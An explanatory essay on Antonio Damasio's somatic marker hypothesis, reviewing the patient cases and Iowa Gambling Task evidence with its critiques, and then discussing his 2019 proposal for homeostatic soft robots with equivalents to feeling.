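# Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis and his case for feeling machines

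## The hypothesis and the brain-injured patients behind it

The neurologist Antonio Damasio developed the somatic marker hypothesis, his account of how people make decisions, while working at the University of Iowa. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he argued that practical reasoning needs help from the body. He proposed that people learn from experience to associate some options with bodily reactions, which steer them away from bad choices and towards good ones, often before they have thought much. The error of the title is René Descartes' separation of mind from body. Damasio granted that emotion can wreck a decision, but argued that its absence can too. In 2019 he and Kingson Man applied the idea to robots, so the evidence for it now also bears on whether intelligence needs feeling.

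Damasio uses "emotion" and "feeling" in narrow senses. An *emotion* is a pattern of bodily and brain changes that an event or a thought sets off, and it need not be conscious. A *feeling* is the conscious experience of the body's state, including the changes that make up an emotion. *Homeostasis* is the regulation of internal states, such as temperature and blood sugar, within the range in which the organism can survive. The *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, or vmPFC, is the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, where Damasio thinks situations become linked to the bodily states they once produced.

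### How a marker works

A *somatic marker* (*soma* is Greek for body) is a bodily reaction, or the brain's re-creation of one, that a person has come to associate with an option through past experience. It biases the person for or against choosing that option. Suppose a colleague invites Anna to invest her savings in his new restaurant. Some years ago she invested in a friend's shop, and it failed.

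The process starts with that earlier loss of money, when Anna's stomach tightened and her heart raced. On Damasio's account, people are born with a bias towards some bodily states and against others, roughly according to whether they favour or threaten homeostasis. Upbringing and experience then extend the bias to things with no obvious connection to survival, such as business contracts.

Next, Anna's vmPFC stores a link between that class of situation and that type of bodily state. Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, specified that the region holds only this link, not the facts about the shop or the state of her stomach. He chose the vmPFC partly because of its anatomy. It receives signals from all the senses, and it was the only frontal area then known to send signals to the centres that control the heart, gut and glands.

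When the colleague makes his offer, Anna imagines how it might turn out. The thought of failure activates the stored link, and the old bodily state comes back by one of two routes. In the *body loop*, the vmPFC and the amygdala (a small structure deep in the brain that helps trigger emotions) change the body. Her stomach tightens again, and the brain areas that map the body register the change. In the *as-if body loop*, those areas take on the pattern they would have shown if her stomach had tightened, but her stomach doesn't change. Damasio thought the body loop came first, both in evolution and in childhood, and that adults may use the as-if loop more often.

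Either way, the revived state now influences how Anna responds to the option. She may notice it as a gut feeling that the deal is bad. Even if she doesn't notice it, it can still bias her, for instance through the chemical messenger dopamine, and may make her reluctant. She might drop the offer at once, or she might keep deliberating while staying focused on the bad outcome, since Damasio also thought that markers strengthen attention and working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it. Markers can also be positive. Damasio explained people's willingness to sit through medical school by the good bodily state that comes with imagining the result.

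Damasio accepted that people make many daily decisions without any feeling, because the marker never reaches consciousness. So even if he is right about markers, it follows only that good decisions need emotion in his sense, not that they need feeling.

Damasio argued that people need markers because most decisions involve too much to calculate. Every option has many possible consequences, those have consequences of their own, and working memory holds only a few items. Someone who relied on calculation alone would take far too long, or lose track and give up. A marker reduces the number of options first, and cost-benefit reasoning can then deal with the rest. This argument is plausible, but it shows only that a decision-maker with a limited memory needs some way of narrowing the options, which might have nothing to do with the body. Damasio relied on brain-injured patients for evidence that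 the body is involved.

### Phineas Gage

In September 1848 Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman, was packing explosive powder into rock near Cavendish, Vermont, when it went off. The blast drove his tamping iron, a rod three feet seven inches long and over thirteen pounds in weight, through his left cheek, the front of his brain and the top of his skull. Gage was talking within minutes. Within two months he had recovered physically, though he lost the sight in his left eye.

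Most of what we know about Gage's character after the accident comes from his doctor, John Harlow, who wrote his main account twenty years later. Harlow described Gage as shrewd, persistent and temperate before the accident. Afterwards, Harlow wrote, Gage swore, ignored advice and abandoned plans as soon as he had made them, and his employers would not take him back. In retelling the case, Damasio stressed the gap between these failures and the abilities Gage seemed to have kept, such as language, memory and skill with his hands.

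No one examined Gage's brain after his death, but his skull survives in a Harvard museum. Hanna Damasio, a neurologist and Antonio's wife, and her colleagues used photographs and measurements of the skull to reconstruct the injury by computer, and published the result in 1994. They passed a virtual rod through a model brain of about the right size, along the paths that the damage to the bone allowed. On the most likely path, the rod would have destroyed lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes, including part of the vmPFC, with more damage on the left, but spared the areas for movement and speech.

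Later reconstructions disagree. In 2004, Peter Ratiu and colleagues concluded from a CT scan of the skull that the rod had injured only the left frontal lobe. John Van Horn and colleagues' 2012 reconstruction also limited the damage to the left side, and emphasized the long nerve fibres that the rod would have cut. This complicates the comparison with Damasio's own patients, whose damage is on both sides.

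The account of Gage's decline is even less reliable. Damasio mentions in passing that Gage was at times a stagecoach driver in Chile. Malcolm Macmillan, a psychologist who has studied the historical records of the case, found evidence that he did this work for years. A coach driver has to manage horses, deal with passengers and turn up on time, so a man who could not plan or keep a job seems unlikely to have lasted. Gage may have regained some of the abilities he had lost.

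Harlow did not describe any loss of feeling either. He wrote of a man with strong "animal passions", which sounds more like too much emotion than too little. Damasio thought Gage's emotions were probably impaired in the same way as his patients', but conceded that the record leaves this uncertain. Gage's case is therefore very weak evidence for the hypothesis.

### Elliot

Damasio got the idea from a patient he calls Elliot. Paul Eslinger and Damasio had already described a patient with the initials EVR in a 1985 medical report. Two philosophical critiques, Colombetti's *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* (2008) and Linquist and Bartol's *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, identify EVR as Elliot, and the two histories match.

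At 32 he was chief accountant of a home-building firm. At 35 he learned that he had a meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. It had grown to the size of a small orange and was pressing both frontal lobes upward. Surgeons removed it and the frontal tissue it had damaged. Later scans showed damage to the vmPFC on both sides and to the white matter at the core of the right frontal lobe.

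Elliot went back to work after three months. He ignored his relatives' warnings and went into business with a man his firm had dismissed, put in all his savings and went bankrupt. Later employers fired him for disorganisation and lateness. His wife left him, and a month after the divorce he married again, also against advice. That marriage lasted two years. Colombetti quotes the 1985 report on his smaller failures: he took two hours to get ready in the morning, and hours more to choose a restaurant, going over each one's seating plan and menu. When he had a client's papers to sort, he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date or by size.

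The authorities were refusing Elliot disability benefits because earlier examiners had found nothing wrong with his brain. Damasio's own tests at first seemed to confirm their finding. Elliot's IQ was in the superior range. On two memory tests that distract the patient with counting or calculation, he scored 100 and 95 per cent. Many people with frontal damage fail the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the examiner changes the sorting rule and the patient has to work out the new one, but Elliot completed six categories in seventy sorts. His personality questionnaire was also normal.

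Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then tested Elliot's knowledge of how people behave and found it intact. Elliot could think of as many ways out of an awkward social situation as healthy people could, and he was better at considering the consequences of a tempting misdeed. His reasoning about moral dilemmas fell between the conventional stage, which 89 per cent of middle-class American men have reached by the age of 36, and the stage above it. After producing a long list of sensible options in one session, he added: "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

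Damasio came to think that Elliot lacked feeling. Elliot told the story of his own ruin like an uninvolved spectator, and in many hours of conversation Damasio saw no sadness or impatience in him. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot himself said that subjects that used to stir strong emotion in him no longer did. Damasio suspected that this lack of emotion kept Elliot from giving different options different values. By 1994 Damasio's group had studied twelve patients with similar damage, and he reported that all of them combined poor decisions with flat emotion.

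### Skin responses to disturbing pictures

In *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990) looked for a physical sign of that flatness. When something arouses a person, the sweat glands release slightly more sweat and the skin conducts electricity better. Electrodes can detect this change, called the *skin conductance response*. The Iowa team compared three groups: healthy people, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes, and patients with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain and a record of bad decisions in daily life. Everyone watched a long series of slides. Most showed bland scenery or abstract patterns, but occasionally one showed a disaster or a mutilated body.

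Both comparison groups responded to the disturbing slides and hardly at all to the bland ones. The vmPFC patients' recordings stayed flat throughout. Yet these patients still responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath, so their sweat glands and the nerves that control them were working. They had also paid attention, since they could describe the pictures afterwards and explain what was horrible about them. One patient remarked that he knew he ought to be disturbed but was not. Damasio's 1996 summary reports this pattern without group sizes or average responses. He counted it among his main reasons for pursuing the hypothesis.

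Linquist and Bartol point to a second part of the experiment that complicates Damasio's claim. When the patients described the pictures aloud, their skin responses rose as healthy people's did. So the injury had not destroyed the connection between a horrible scene and a bodily reaction, because something about putting the scene into words was enough to bring the reaction back. That fits a weaker version of the claim, in which the connection survives but no longer works unprompted. Linquist and Bartol also object that nobody in the study had to decide anything, so a link between flat skin responses and bad decisions remains an inference.

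### Other explanations for the failures

Elliot's case shows that a person can have excellent test scores and still make ruinous decisions. This one clear example is enough to refute the view that intelligence, memory and a knowledge of social rules guarantee sensible choices. But it can't show which loss caused his bad decisions. A tumour the size of an orange is unlikely to have damaged only his capacity for feeling, so his coldness and his bad decisions could be separate effects of the same injury.

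Other impairments could also explain these patients' bad decisions. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) tested how well people interpret nonverbal expressions of emotion. It compared 20 patients with damage involving the vmPFC, 9 with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the vmPFC group did worse than the healthy volunteers. A man who misreads other people may well trust the wrong business partner, regardless of his own bodily responses. Damasio himself suggested another possibility, that such patients' images of the future may fade before they can act on them. He fit this into his hypothesis by supposing that markers normally hold those images steady.

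The choice of patients for the skin study adds to the difficulty. The Iowa team selected people who had the injury and made bad decisions, but did not compare them with people who had the same injury and still made good ones. If the second group's skin responses had also been flat, the flatness could hardly explain the first group's bad decisions.

### One hypothesis or several?

Colombetti argues that more experiments will not settle the matter until researchers are clear about which claim they are testing. She finds two in Damasio's writings. The general claim is that markers embody preferences and that people need them to choose at all, so someone without markers should dither endlessly. The specific claim is that markers lead people to weigh long-term outcomes, so someone without them should choose readily but badly, favoring immediate rewards. Elliot fits the first description when choosing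 a restaurant and the second in business, which may be why the two claims have been so easy to confuse.

A strong thesis about intelligence and feeling would need the general claim, which is also the harder one to test. A marker may be a change in sweating, heart rate, muscle tension or hormones, or it may work through the as-if loop and involve no change in the body at all. If a patient with no skin response chooses well, a defender can always credit some other marker that nobody measured. Colombetti concludes that the claim is virtually impossible to disprove as it stands.

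Linquist and Bartol count at least 38 versions of the hypothesis, which differ over whether markers are necessary or merely useful, whether they improve speed or accuracy, and when in a decision they act. Damasio mostly places them in the middle, where a person weighs up options. Linquist and Bartol think his own evidence better supports a role at the start or the end. Elliot reasoned well whenever an examiner gave him a problem, so perhaps in daily life he lacked the signal that a choice was due, which the examiner had supplied. Or perhaps he could decide but couldn't get himself to act. The 1985 report describes a man who had little spontaneous motivation and whom nothing seemed to propel into his daily routines.

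They admit that tests on one patient are weak evidence, and Damasio's side can reasonably reply that four of Saver's five tasks required Elliot to list, plan or predict, but not to commit himself to a course of action. The reports conflict on moral dilemmas, where he did have to commit himself. In 1985 he answered without hesitation, while in 1991 he was reluctant and needed prompting. None of the tasks made him live with the result of one choice while he made the next. So the ability Damasio most wanted to explain, putting a value on options and picking one, had barely been tested. His group needed a task in which people choose repeatedly under uncertainty and gain or lose by it, and the Iowa Gambling Task was their attempt to build one.

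## The Iowa Gambling Task and the dispute over its results

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at Iowa introduced the task in 1994. The player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and four decks of cards, A to D, and turns over one card at a time from any deck. Every card wins money, and some cards also carry a penalty. The experimenter tells the player that some decks are worse than others, but doesn't say which ones or reveal that the game will stop after 100 cards.

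### The payoffs

| Deck | Win per card | Penalties in ten cards | Won in ten cards | Lost in ten cards | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 each | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $25 to $75 each | $500 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

On average, a card from deck A or B loses $25 and a card from deck C or D gains $25, so someone who took 25 cards from each deck would roughly break even.

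The order of the cards makes it hard to see at first which decks lose money over time. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) reprints the card-by-card schedule, in which deck B's first penalty comes on the ninth card. After eight cards from deck B a player is $800 up, compared with $400 after eight cards from deck D. Deck A stays ahead of deck C for only four cards. To do well, players have to give up decks that looked better at the start, a point critics later emphasized.

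### The Iowa experiments

*The somatic marker hypothesis*, a review of the evidence by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), gives the numbers for the early studies. In 1994 Bechara's team compared 44 healthy people with six patients whose damage included the vmPFC. The healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients preferred A and B to the end. Healthy people improved with repetition, but Elliot played several times and never learned.

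According to the review *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (2025), the team considered three explanations: the patients might be too attracted to rewards, indifferent to penalties, or insensitive to future consequences of any kind. To test these, the team reversed the game so that the good decks had larger immediate penalties but even larger occasional rewards. Patients who loved rewards or ignored penalties should have done well at this version. The patients did badly again, so the team settled on the third explanation and called it "myopia for the future".

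In 1996 the team added electrodes to measure sweating in seven patients and 12 healthy people (Dunn and colleagues elsewhere give 15). Both groups' skin responded after a win or a penalty. With some experience, the healthy players also began to sweat slightly more just before choosing a card, and more before decks A and B than before C and D. The Iowa group took this small rise, the *anticipatory skin conductance response*, as a measure of a somatic marker. The patients never developed it. Patients with amygdala damage also play badly, and Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, note that their skin does not respond even to wins and losses. This fits the role Damasio gives the amygdala.

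The group's best-known claim comes from *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), by Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues. They interrupted ten healthy players and six vmPFC patients after the first 20 cards, and then every ten cards, to ask what they knew and felt about the game. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about card 50 and could explain them by about card 80. Yet the team reported that, before having any hunch, these players already favoured the good decks and sweated when about to choose from the bad ones. About three in ten of the healthy players never could explain the decks but still played well. Half of the patients worked out the game but kept choosing the bad decks.

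If these findings hold, bodily signals guide people's choices before they know why they are making them, and knowledge without those signals is not enough to choose well. The finding about the patients has held up better than the one about healthy players.

### How much the players knew

Tiago Maia and James McClelland, then at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that the Iowa questions were so vague that players might not mention ideas they were still unsure of. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), they gave 20 students the original questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire. The questionnaire asked students to rate each deck, to pick the deck they would keep if they could keep only one, and to estimate how much each deck paid, how often it produced losses and how large those losses were.

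Most players who answered the detailed questions could identify a good deck at the first interruption, after only 20 cards. A deck counted as good if it was one of the two that had paid best so far in that player's own game, since A and B may be the best decks early on. When players chose well by this standard, they could nearly always give figures that justified the choice. If anything, their answers were better than their play. Maia and McClelland also pointed out that the 1997 evidence that players chose well before having any hunch was not statistically significant. They accepted that their own results don't prove that conscious knowledge caused the good choices. But if what players consciously know is enough to account for their choices, an unconscious signal isn't needed to explain them.

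Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the hypothesis had never required players to be ignorant of which decks are bad, only that an emotional signal help them choose. This is consistent with *Descartes' Error*, which allows for conscious markers, but Dunn and colleagues see it as a retreat from what the group had earlier said about the task. The reply is stronger on the patients. If healthy players sweat because they know which decks are bad, the patients who knew this should have sweated too, but they did not.

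The 2004 paper had already suggested that the injury might cut the connections from knowledge to sweating and from knowledge to action. The patients would then neither sweat nor choose well, but the missing sweat would not cause the bad choices. Maia and McClelland (2005) reanalysed their data using the Iowa group's own definition of the good decks, and found that at least 80 per cent of their players knew by card 50 that C and D were better. They found no significant evidence in the 1997 study that players sweated more when about to choose from the bad decks any earlier than card 50. So in healthy people the sweating could follow from the knowledge. An unconscious signal may still exist, but the 1997 experiment is no longer strong evidence for one.

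It's also unclear what the sweating indicates. Decks A and B have worse totals than C and D, but they also have bigger wins and bigger penalties. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues built a version in which the good decks had the bigger amounts. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing them. Damasio's group answered that markers can be positive, so this sweating might reflect attraction. If so, the same bodily change would mean "avoid" in one game and "take" in the other, and the brain would need another signal to tell them apart. Maia and McClelland noted that Damasio's group had not produced evidence of one.

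### Reordering the cards

In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage* (2005), Fellows and Farah offered a rival explanation of the patients' failure. They changed only the order of the cards within each deck, so that A and B no longer looked good at the start. The vmPFC patients did badly on the original game, as in Iowa, but on the reordered game their overall performance was indistinguishable from that of healthy people.

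Fellows and Farah concluded that the patients' main problem was with *reversal learning*, or changing a response when it stops being rewarded. Other tests support this. In 1994 Rolls and colleagues had patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes learn to touch one pattern on a screen and leave another alone. When the experimenters reversed the rule, the patients could say that it had changed, but they kept responding in the old way. Similarly, some patients in the Iowa task knew which decks were bad and still chose them.

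This result is a serious problem for the Iowa account. The reordered decks have the same totals as the original decks and are just as uncertain, so on that account a patient without markers should find them just as hard. The result also casts doubt on "myopia for the future", which Maia and McClelland thought described the task poorly in any case, because any penalty arrives with the card.

Bechara and colleagues replied that reversing a preference requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They added that their patients do leave a bad deck after a penalty, though they return to it sooner and more often than healthy people. Many vmPFC patients, including Elliot, also do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, even though its sorting rule changes. Maia and McClelland answered that card sorting requires people to switch attention from one feature, such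 as colour, to another, and that this switching depends on a different part of the frontal lobes. They also doubted that reversal needs the body. The vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, and damage to the connected parts of the striatum also impairs reversal.

Markers may still act as a bodily stop signal, helping people abandon a choice that used to pay. But that hypothesis is much narrower than the general claim Colombetti found in Damasio's writings, that people need markers to choose at all.

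A low score alone does not show that a player lacks somatic markers, because it can have other causes. Fellows and Farah found that patients with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes also played badly, and a reversal problem did not explain their scores. Bechara and colleagues agree that these patients play badly, and attribute their scores to problems with working memory and other cognitive functions.

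### People with less feedback from the body

A more direct test is to give the task to people whose brains receive fewer signals from their bodies. North and O'Carroll (2001) tested people with spinal cord injuries at the sixth neck vertebra, which block much of the feeling from the body below. Those with injuries played as well as healthy people. Heims and colleagues (2004) tested six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that produce automatic reactions such as sweating and changes in heart rate. The patients played better than the comparison group, so the small sample can't explain why the study found no impairment.

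Damasio's theory can accommodate both results. The brain of a woman with a spinal injury may get no signal from a tightening stomach when she is about to take a card from deck A. But the as-if body loop doesn't need one, so she could still have a marker and avoid the deck. Some real signals from the body also remain. North and O'Carroll mention hormones and the nerves of the face, and Heims and colleagues note that their patients still had muscle feedback.

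A bad score would also have supported the theory. The Iowa group did report mild impairment in 20 people with damage to the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, though by 2006 they had published this only in conference abstracts. No score on the task can count against the theory if poor play shows that the body loop matters and normal play shows that the as-if loop has taken over. Dunn and colleagues, like Colombetti, doubt that anyone could disprove the theory, because a decisive test would have to block both the simulation and every route from the body to the brain.

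More specific versions of the hypothesis would be easier to test. In 2004 Bechara suggested that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the as-if loop when they are predictable. If he is right, people with little bodily feedback should struggle with the gambling task, but these two groups did not. Researchers could also use brain imaging to check whether the as-if loop is more active in such people. There is already a hint that it may not be in people with autonomic failure. Critchley and colleagues (2003) scanned 15 people with the disease and found less grey matter in two areas that represent the state of the body. These areas belong to the as-if loop, so the patients may have had weaker simulation of bodily states as well as weaker signals from the body.

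The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) is harsher. It treats Damasio's hypothesis as a weakened revival of the nineteenth-century James–Lange theory, which held that emotional feelings depend on signals from the body. It finds the evidence against this dependence overwhelming. The gambling results alone don't justify so strong a verdict, but they do suggest that people can manage the task with much less information from the body than one would expect from Damasio's hypothesis.

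### The attraction of deck B

The Iowa group usually scored players by the number of cards they took from decks C and D minus the number they took from A and B, which hides differences within each pair. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, counted each deck separately for the students who had answered the original Iowa questions. On average they took 14 cards from deck A, 27 from B, 31 from C and 28 from D. About 59 good cards out of 100 looks like successful learning, but these players took deck B, a losing deck, almost as often as deck D. Someone who avoided deck A as much as they did and chose at random among the other three would average about 57 good cards.

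Deck A leaves the player worse off on half of its cards, more often than any other deck. Deck C has just as many penalties, but most are no larger than the $50 win, so the player loses money on roughly one card in eight. Players may therefore be avoiding frequent losses, without much regard for the long-run total.

Chiu and Lin tested this with 48 students. They raised the amounts so that every penalty in deck C produced a visible loss, but kept the totals over ten cards the same. In both rounds, the students chose from deck C about as rarely as from deck A, and preferred B and D. The long-run totals had no significant effect on their choices in either round.

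More than one laboratory has found this pattern. Latibeaudiere and colleagues cite an earlier review in which participants took deck B as often as deck D in 13 of 17 studies. Close questioning may reduce the effect. The students who filled in Maia and McClelland's questionnaire took 22 cards from B and 33 from D, though the two groups did not differ significantly.

The Iowa group used the task to explain healthy people's foresight, but if many healthy people keep choosing deck B, which loses money, there is less foresight to explain. Markers that registered how often a deck brings losses, as a defender could propose, would steer people towards deck B, the wrong choice. Dunn and colleagues add that around 20 per cent of healthy adults choose more bad cards than good ones. Some of these people have normal anticipatory responses, and the Iowa group classed them, after the fact, as risk-takers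 who override their markers.

### Pooled results from healthy people

Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined the studies that had measured sweating in healthy players. Across 15 studies and 1,147 people, anticipatory sweating correlated with good performance at r = .22, which means the two share about 5 per cent of their variation (.22 squared). The result was consistent across studies and showed no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive findings over null ones.

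Eight studies, with 678 people in total, compared how much people sweated before choosing from the bad decks and from the good ones. The average effect was r = .10, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation, and publication bias is likely. Two studies of 12 people each found very large effects (.73 and .77), while a study of 445 people found .09. Both averages depend heavily on that large study, which supplies 68 per cent of the weight in this analysis and 40 per cent in the other.

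The smaller figure is more damaging, because a marker can steer someone away from deck A only if the body reacts differently to deck A than to deck C. An effect of this size could still be real, and skin conductance is a crude measure that may miss most of what the body does. But the effect is much weaker than the clear contrast the Iowa group reported.

Results conflict on whether players need the response. Merchán-Clavellino, Salguero-Alcañiz and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders*, divided 29 students by whether they sweated more before choosing from the bad decks or the good ones. The 15 who sweated more before the bad decks took 56 good cards on average, and the other 14 took 49. This supports Damasio, though it can't show that the sweating caused the better play. But Crone and colleagues (2004) split 96 students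 into good, moderate and poor players of a modified version, and found that only the good players sweated more before bad decks, although the moderate ones also learned the game. Fernie and Tunney found that 32 postgraduates learned to choose well after about 40 cards without sweating differently before good and bad decks.

Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow looked for somatic markers in another game, in which players pump up a balloon on a screen to earn points and lose them if it bursts. Jarrett (2017) reports in *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test* that players in their three studies sweated more after a burst. But how much they were sweating at a given moment did not predict whether they would pump again or bank their points, so the bodily reaction did not seem to guide the next choice.

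### What the patients' failure shows

People with vmPFC damage play the original game badly, and researchers outside Iowa have found this too. Some patients play badly even when they know which decks are bad. This is good evidence that a person can understand a choice and still fail to act on that understanding, and it gives laboratory support to what Damasio saw in Elliot.

It's much less clear that missing bodily signals cause the poor performance. In 2005 Naccache and colleagues described a patient, RMB, with damage to the inner and lower part of the left frontal lobe. RMB responded normally to emotional pictures, both in skin conductance and by self-report, but still did badly on the gambling task. The case shows that a person can play badly without having flat emotions, but one patient isn't enough to settle the matter, and RMB might have lacked markers during the game.

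Patients with vmPFC damage sometimes make better decisions than healthy people. Shiv and colleagues (2005) found that they did better in an investment game because earlier wins and losses influenced them less. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (2021) describes a patient with damage on both sides who had an advantage in a betting task, and suggests that weaker biases allowed more strategic bets. Bechara and colleagues list when emotion helps and when it harms as a question for future research.

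To show that bodily signals cause good choices, researchers would have to change the signals and see the choices change as a result. Martin and colleagues (2004) came close to doing this. They tested people with epilepsy who had implants that stimulate the vagus nerve, a main route for signals from the body's organs to the brain. Each person played twice, once with the stimulator secretly switched on. With stimulation, they chose from the good decks more often as the game went on, and without it, less often. But they started out worse with stimulation, and their overall scores in the two games did not differ.

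## The 2019 proposal for machines with feelings

In 2019 Damasio and Kingson Man, a research scientist at the University of Southern California institute that Damasio helps direct, published *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They proposed a new class of robot, the *feeling machine*, which regulates its own vulnerable body and uses signals about that body's state to judge its actions.

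### The argument

1. Researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. This leaves open whose goals they are. A chess program tries to win because its programmers wanted it to.
2. Living things have a goal of their own, which is to stay alive. They pursue it through homeostasis.
3. In animals with minds, feelings such as hunger and pain tell the animal how well this is going, and so help to steer its behaviour.
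4. An engineer could put a machine in a similar position by giving it a body that can fail and signals about the state of that body.
5. Such a machine might then have a motive of its own, and a way to evaluate its actions by what they do to its body.

None of these steps relies on the Iowa Gambling Task, so the argument would stand even if every criticism of the task were correct, and refuting those criticisms would do little to strengthen it. The argument shares with the older somatic marker hypothesis the idea that value begins with the body.

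The weakest part of the proposal is the suggestion that an intelligent machine should have its own goal at all. In the comments on SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), a blog post about the paper, one reader objected that homeostasis was only the reason intelligence evolved in us, and that people have their own reasons for building it. The blogger added that countless animal species regulated their bodies before one capable of complex abstract thought evolved. So homeostasis is not sufficient for that kind of intelligence, and it may not be necessary either.

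It's also unclear in what sense the robot's goal would be its own, since its designers would decide which temperatures and battery levels count as healthy, just as programmers decide what counts as winning at chess. The main difference is that a robot that fails to maintain its body stops working, while a chess program isn't damaged by losing. Man and Damasio hypothesize that this difference would make the robot more intelligent, which experiments could test.

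### The design

Man and Damasio wanted to use *soft robotics*, which means building robots from flexible materials. These materials can carry sensors throughout and can tear or heal. In a passage quoted by the entertainment site Nerdist, they explain that they would start "by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability" rather than by adding armour or processing power. One material they discuss is an electronic skin with droplets of liquid metal in a stretchy base. When the skin tears, the droplets burst and change the conductivity of the damaged area, which the robot can detect. Other soft materials can close up after a cut, so a robot made of them could recover from damage as well as notice it.

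The robot also has to connect the damage with its causes. Man and Damasio proposed using neural networks that combine several senses, such as sight and touch, and adding signals from inside the body. Suppose a soft robot reaches into a box and broken glass cuts its hand. A network that receives both the camera image and the damage signal can learn to associate the glint of glass with torn skin, and the robot can slow down the next time it sees a similar glint. This resembles what Damasio thought Anna's brain did with her failed investment, but the robot could do all of it without experiencing anything.

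*Artificial consciousness*, a review of work on conscious machines, notes that Man and Damasio considered systems based on *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. Normally a programmer attaches the reward to some outside result, such as points in a game. In the homeostatic version, the reward depends on the machine's internal state. Let D be the distance between that state and the ideal one. The reward for an action is then

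r = D(before) − D(after).

If the ideal battery charge is 80 per cent and the robot is at 30, D is 50. Charging to 60 per cent reduces D to 20 and earns a reward of 30. But if the robot is already at 80 per cent and charges to 100, the reward is −20. Charging can be good or bad depending on what the body needs, much as food is more attractive to a hungry animal.

The idea of building homeostasis into a machine goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who built his *homeostat* in the late 1940s. It had four linked units, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the currents in the others. If a magnet swung too far from the middle, a switch changed that unit's connections at random, and kept changing them until the whole device settled. It could therefore recover from disturbances that Ashby had not prepared it for. *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional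 artificial intelligence* credits Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) with laying down the principles for applying homeostasis to machine intelligence. But the homeostat would remain intact even if its magnets stayed at the edge, whereas Man and Damasio wanted a robot to regulate the conditions it needs to keep working.

### Equivalents to feeling

Man and Damasio predicted that the machines would show equivalents to feeling, work better across a range of environments, and give researchers a platform for studying consciousness, intelligence and feeling.

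Experiments could test whether vulnerable machines work better by comparing them with ordinary ones. "Equivalents to feeling" is harder to define. In Damasio's terms, a signal that functions like a feeling but involves no conscious experience would be closer to an emotion. In the passages Nerdist quotes from their conclusion, Man and Damasio suggest that robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling". They expect expanded intelligence even if the robots never have "full-blown inner experience in the human sense". They therefore claim only that a machine would be more intelligent if it had internal signals that serve some of the same functions as feelings, not that intelligence needs felt experience.

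Damasio has since co-authored a paper that makes a stronger claim. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that AI models that handle text and images need "internal embodiment", a persistent model of their own internal state, to generalize as people do. In one of their examples, a few dots mark out a human figure. People recognise the figure easily, but a model mistook it for a constellation when the picture was slightly rotated. However, Kadambi and colleagues expect more training and better architectures to fix such failures, and they report that a newer model had already improved markedly. If a model can learn to recognise such figures without any internal state to regulate, the original failure was not evidence that it needed one. Kadambi and colleagues also acknowledge that existing tests cover only interactions with the outside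 world, so poor scores can't show what internal embodiment would add.

### What would turn regulation into feeling?

A car has a warning light for low oil, and a phone saves power when its battery runs down. Readers of the SelfAwarePatterns post offered such examples, including processors that slow down when they overheat. These machines track their internal state and some act on it, yet hardly anyone thinks a phone feels hungry. If a soft robot differs from them only in having more sensors, it's hard to see why it should feel anything.

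The blogger replied that the phone's response is only a reflex, and that we might start to speak of feeling if the machine's predictions included its low battery. That would make the machine more flexible. But a delivery robot can plan its route around charging points, and whether it feels anything is still an open question.

Damasio agrees that regulation alone is not enough. In an interview for Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he said that bacteria regulate themselves but have no self. He thinks feeling requires a nervous system that represents the state of the body. He also thinks sensors are not sufficient. Mind Matters (2021) quotes his comment to *Science News* that a robot that detects touch and pain is comparable to one that smiles when you talk to it. He regarded both as ways for a machine to communicate with people, which is different from computing some kind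 of internal experience.

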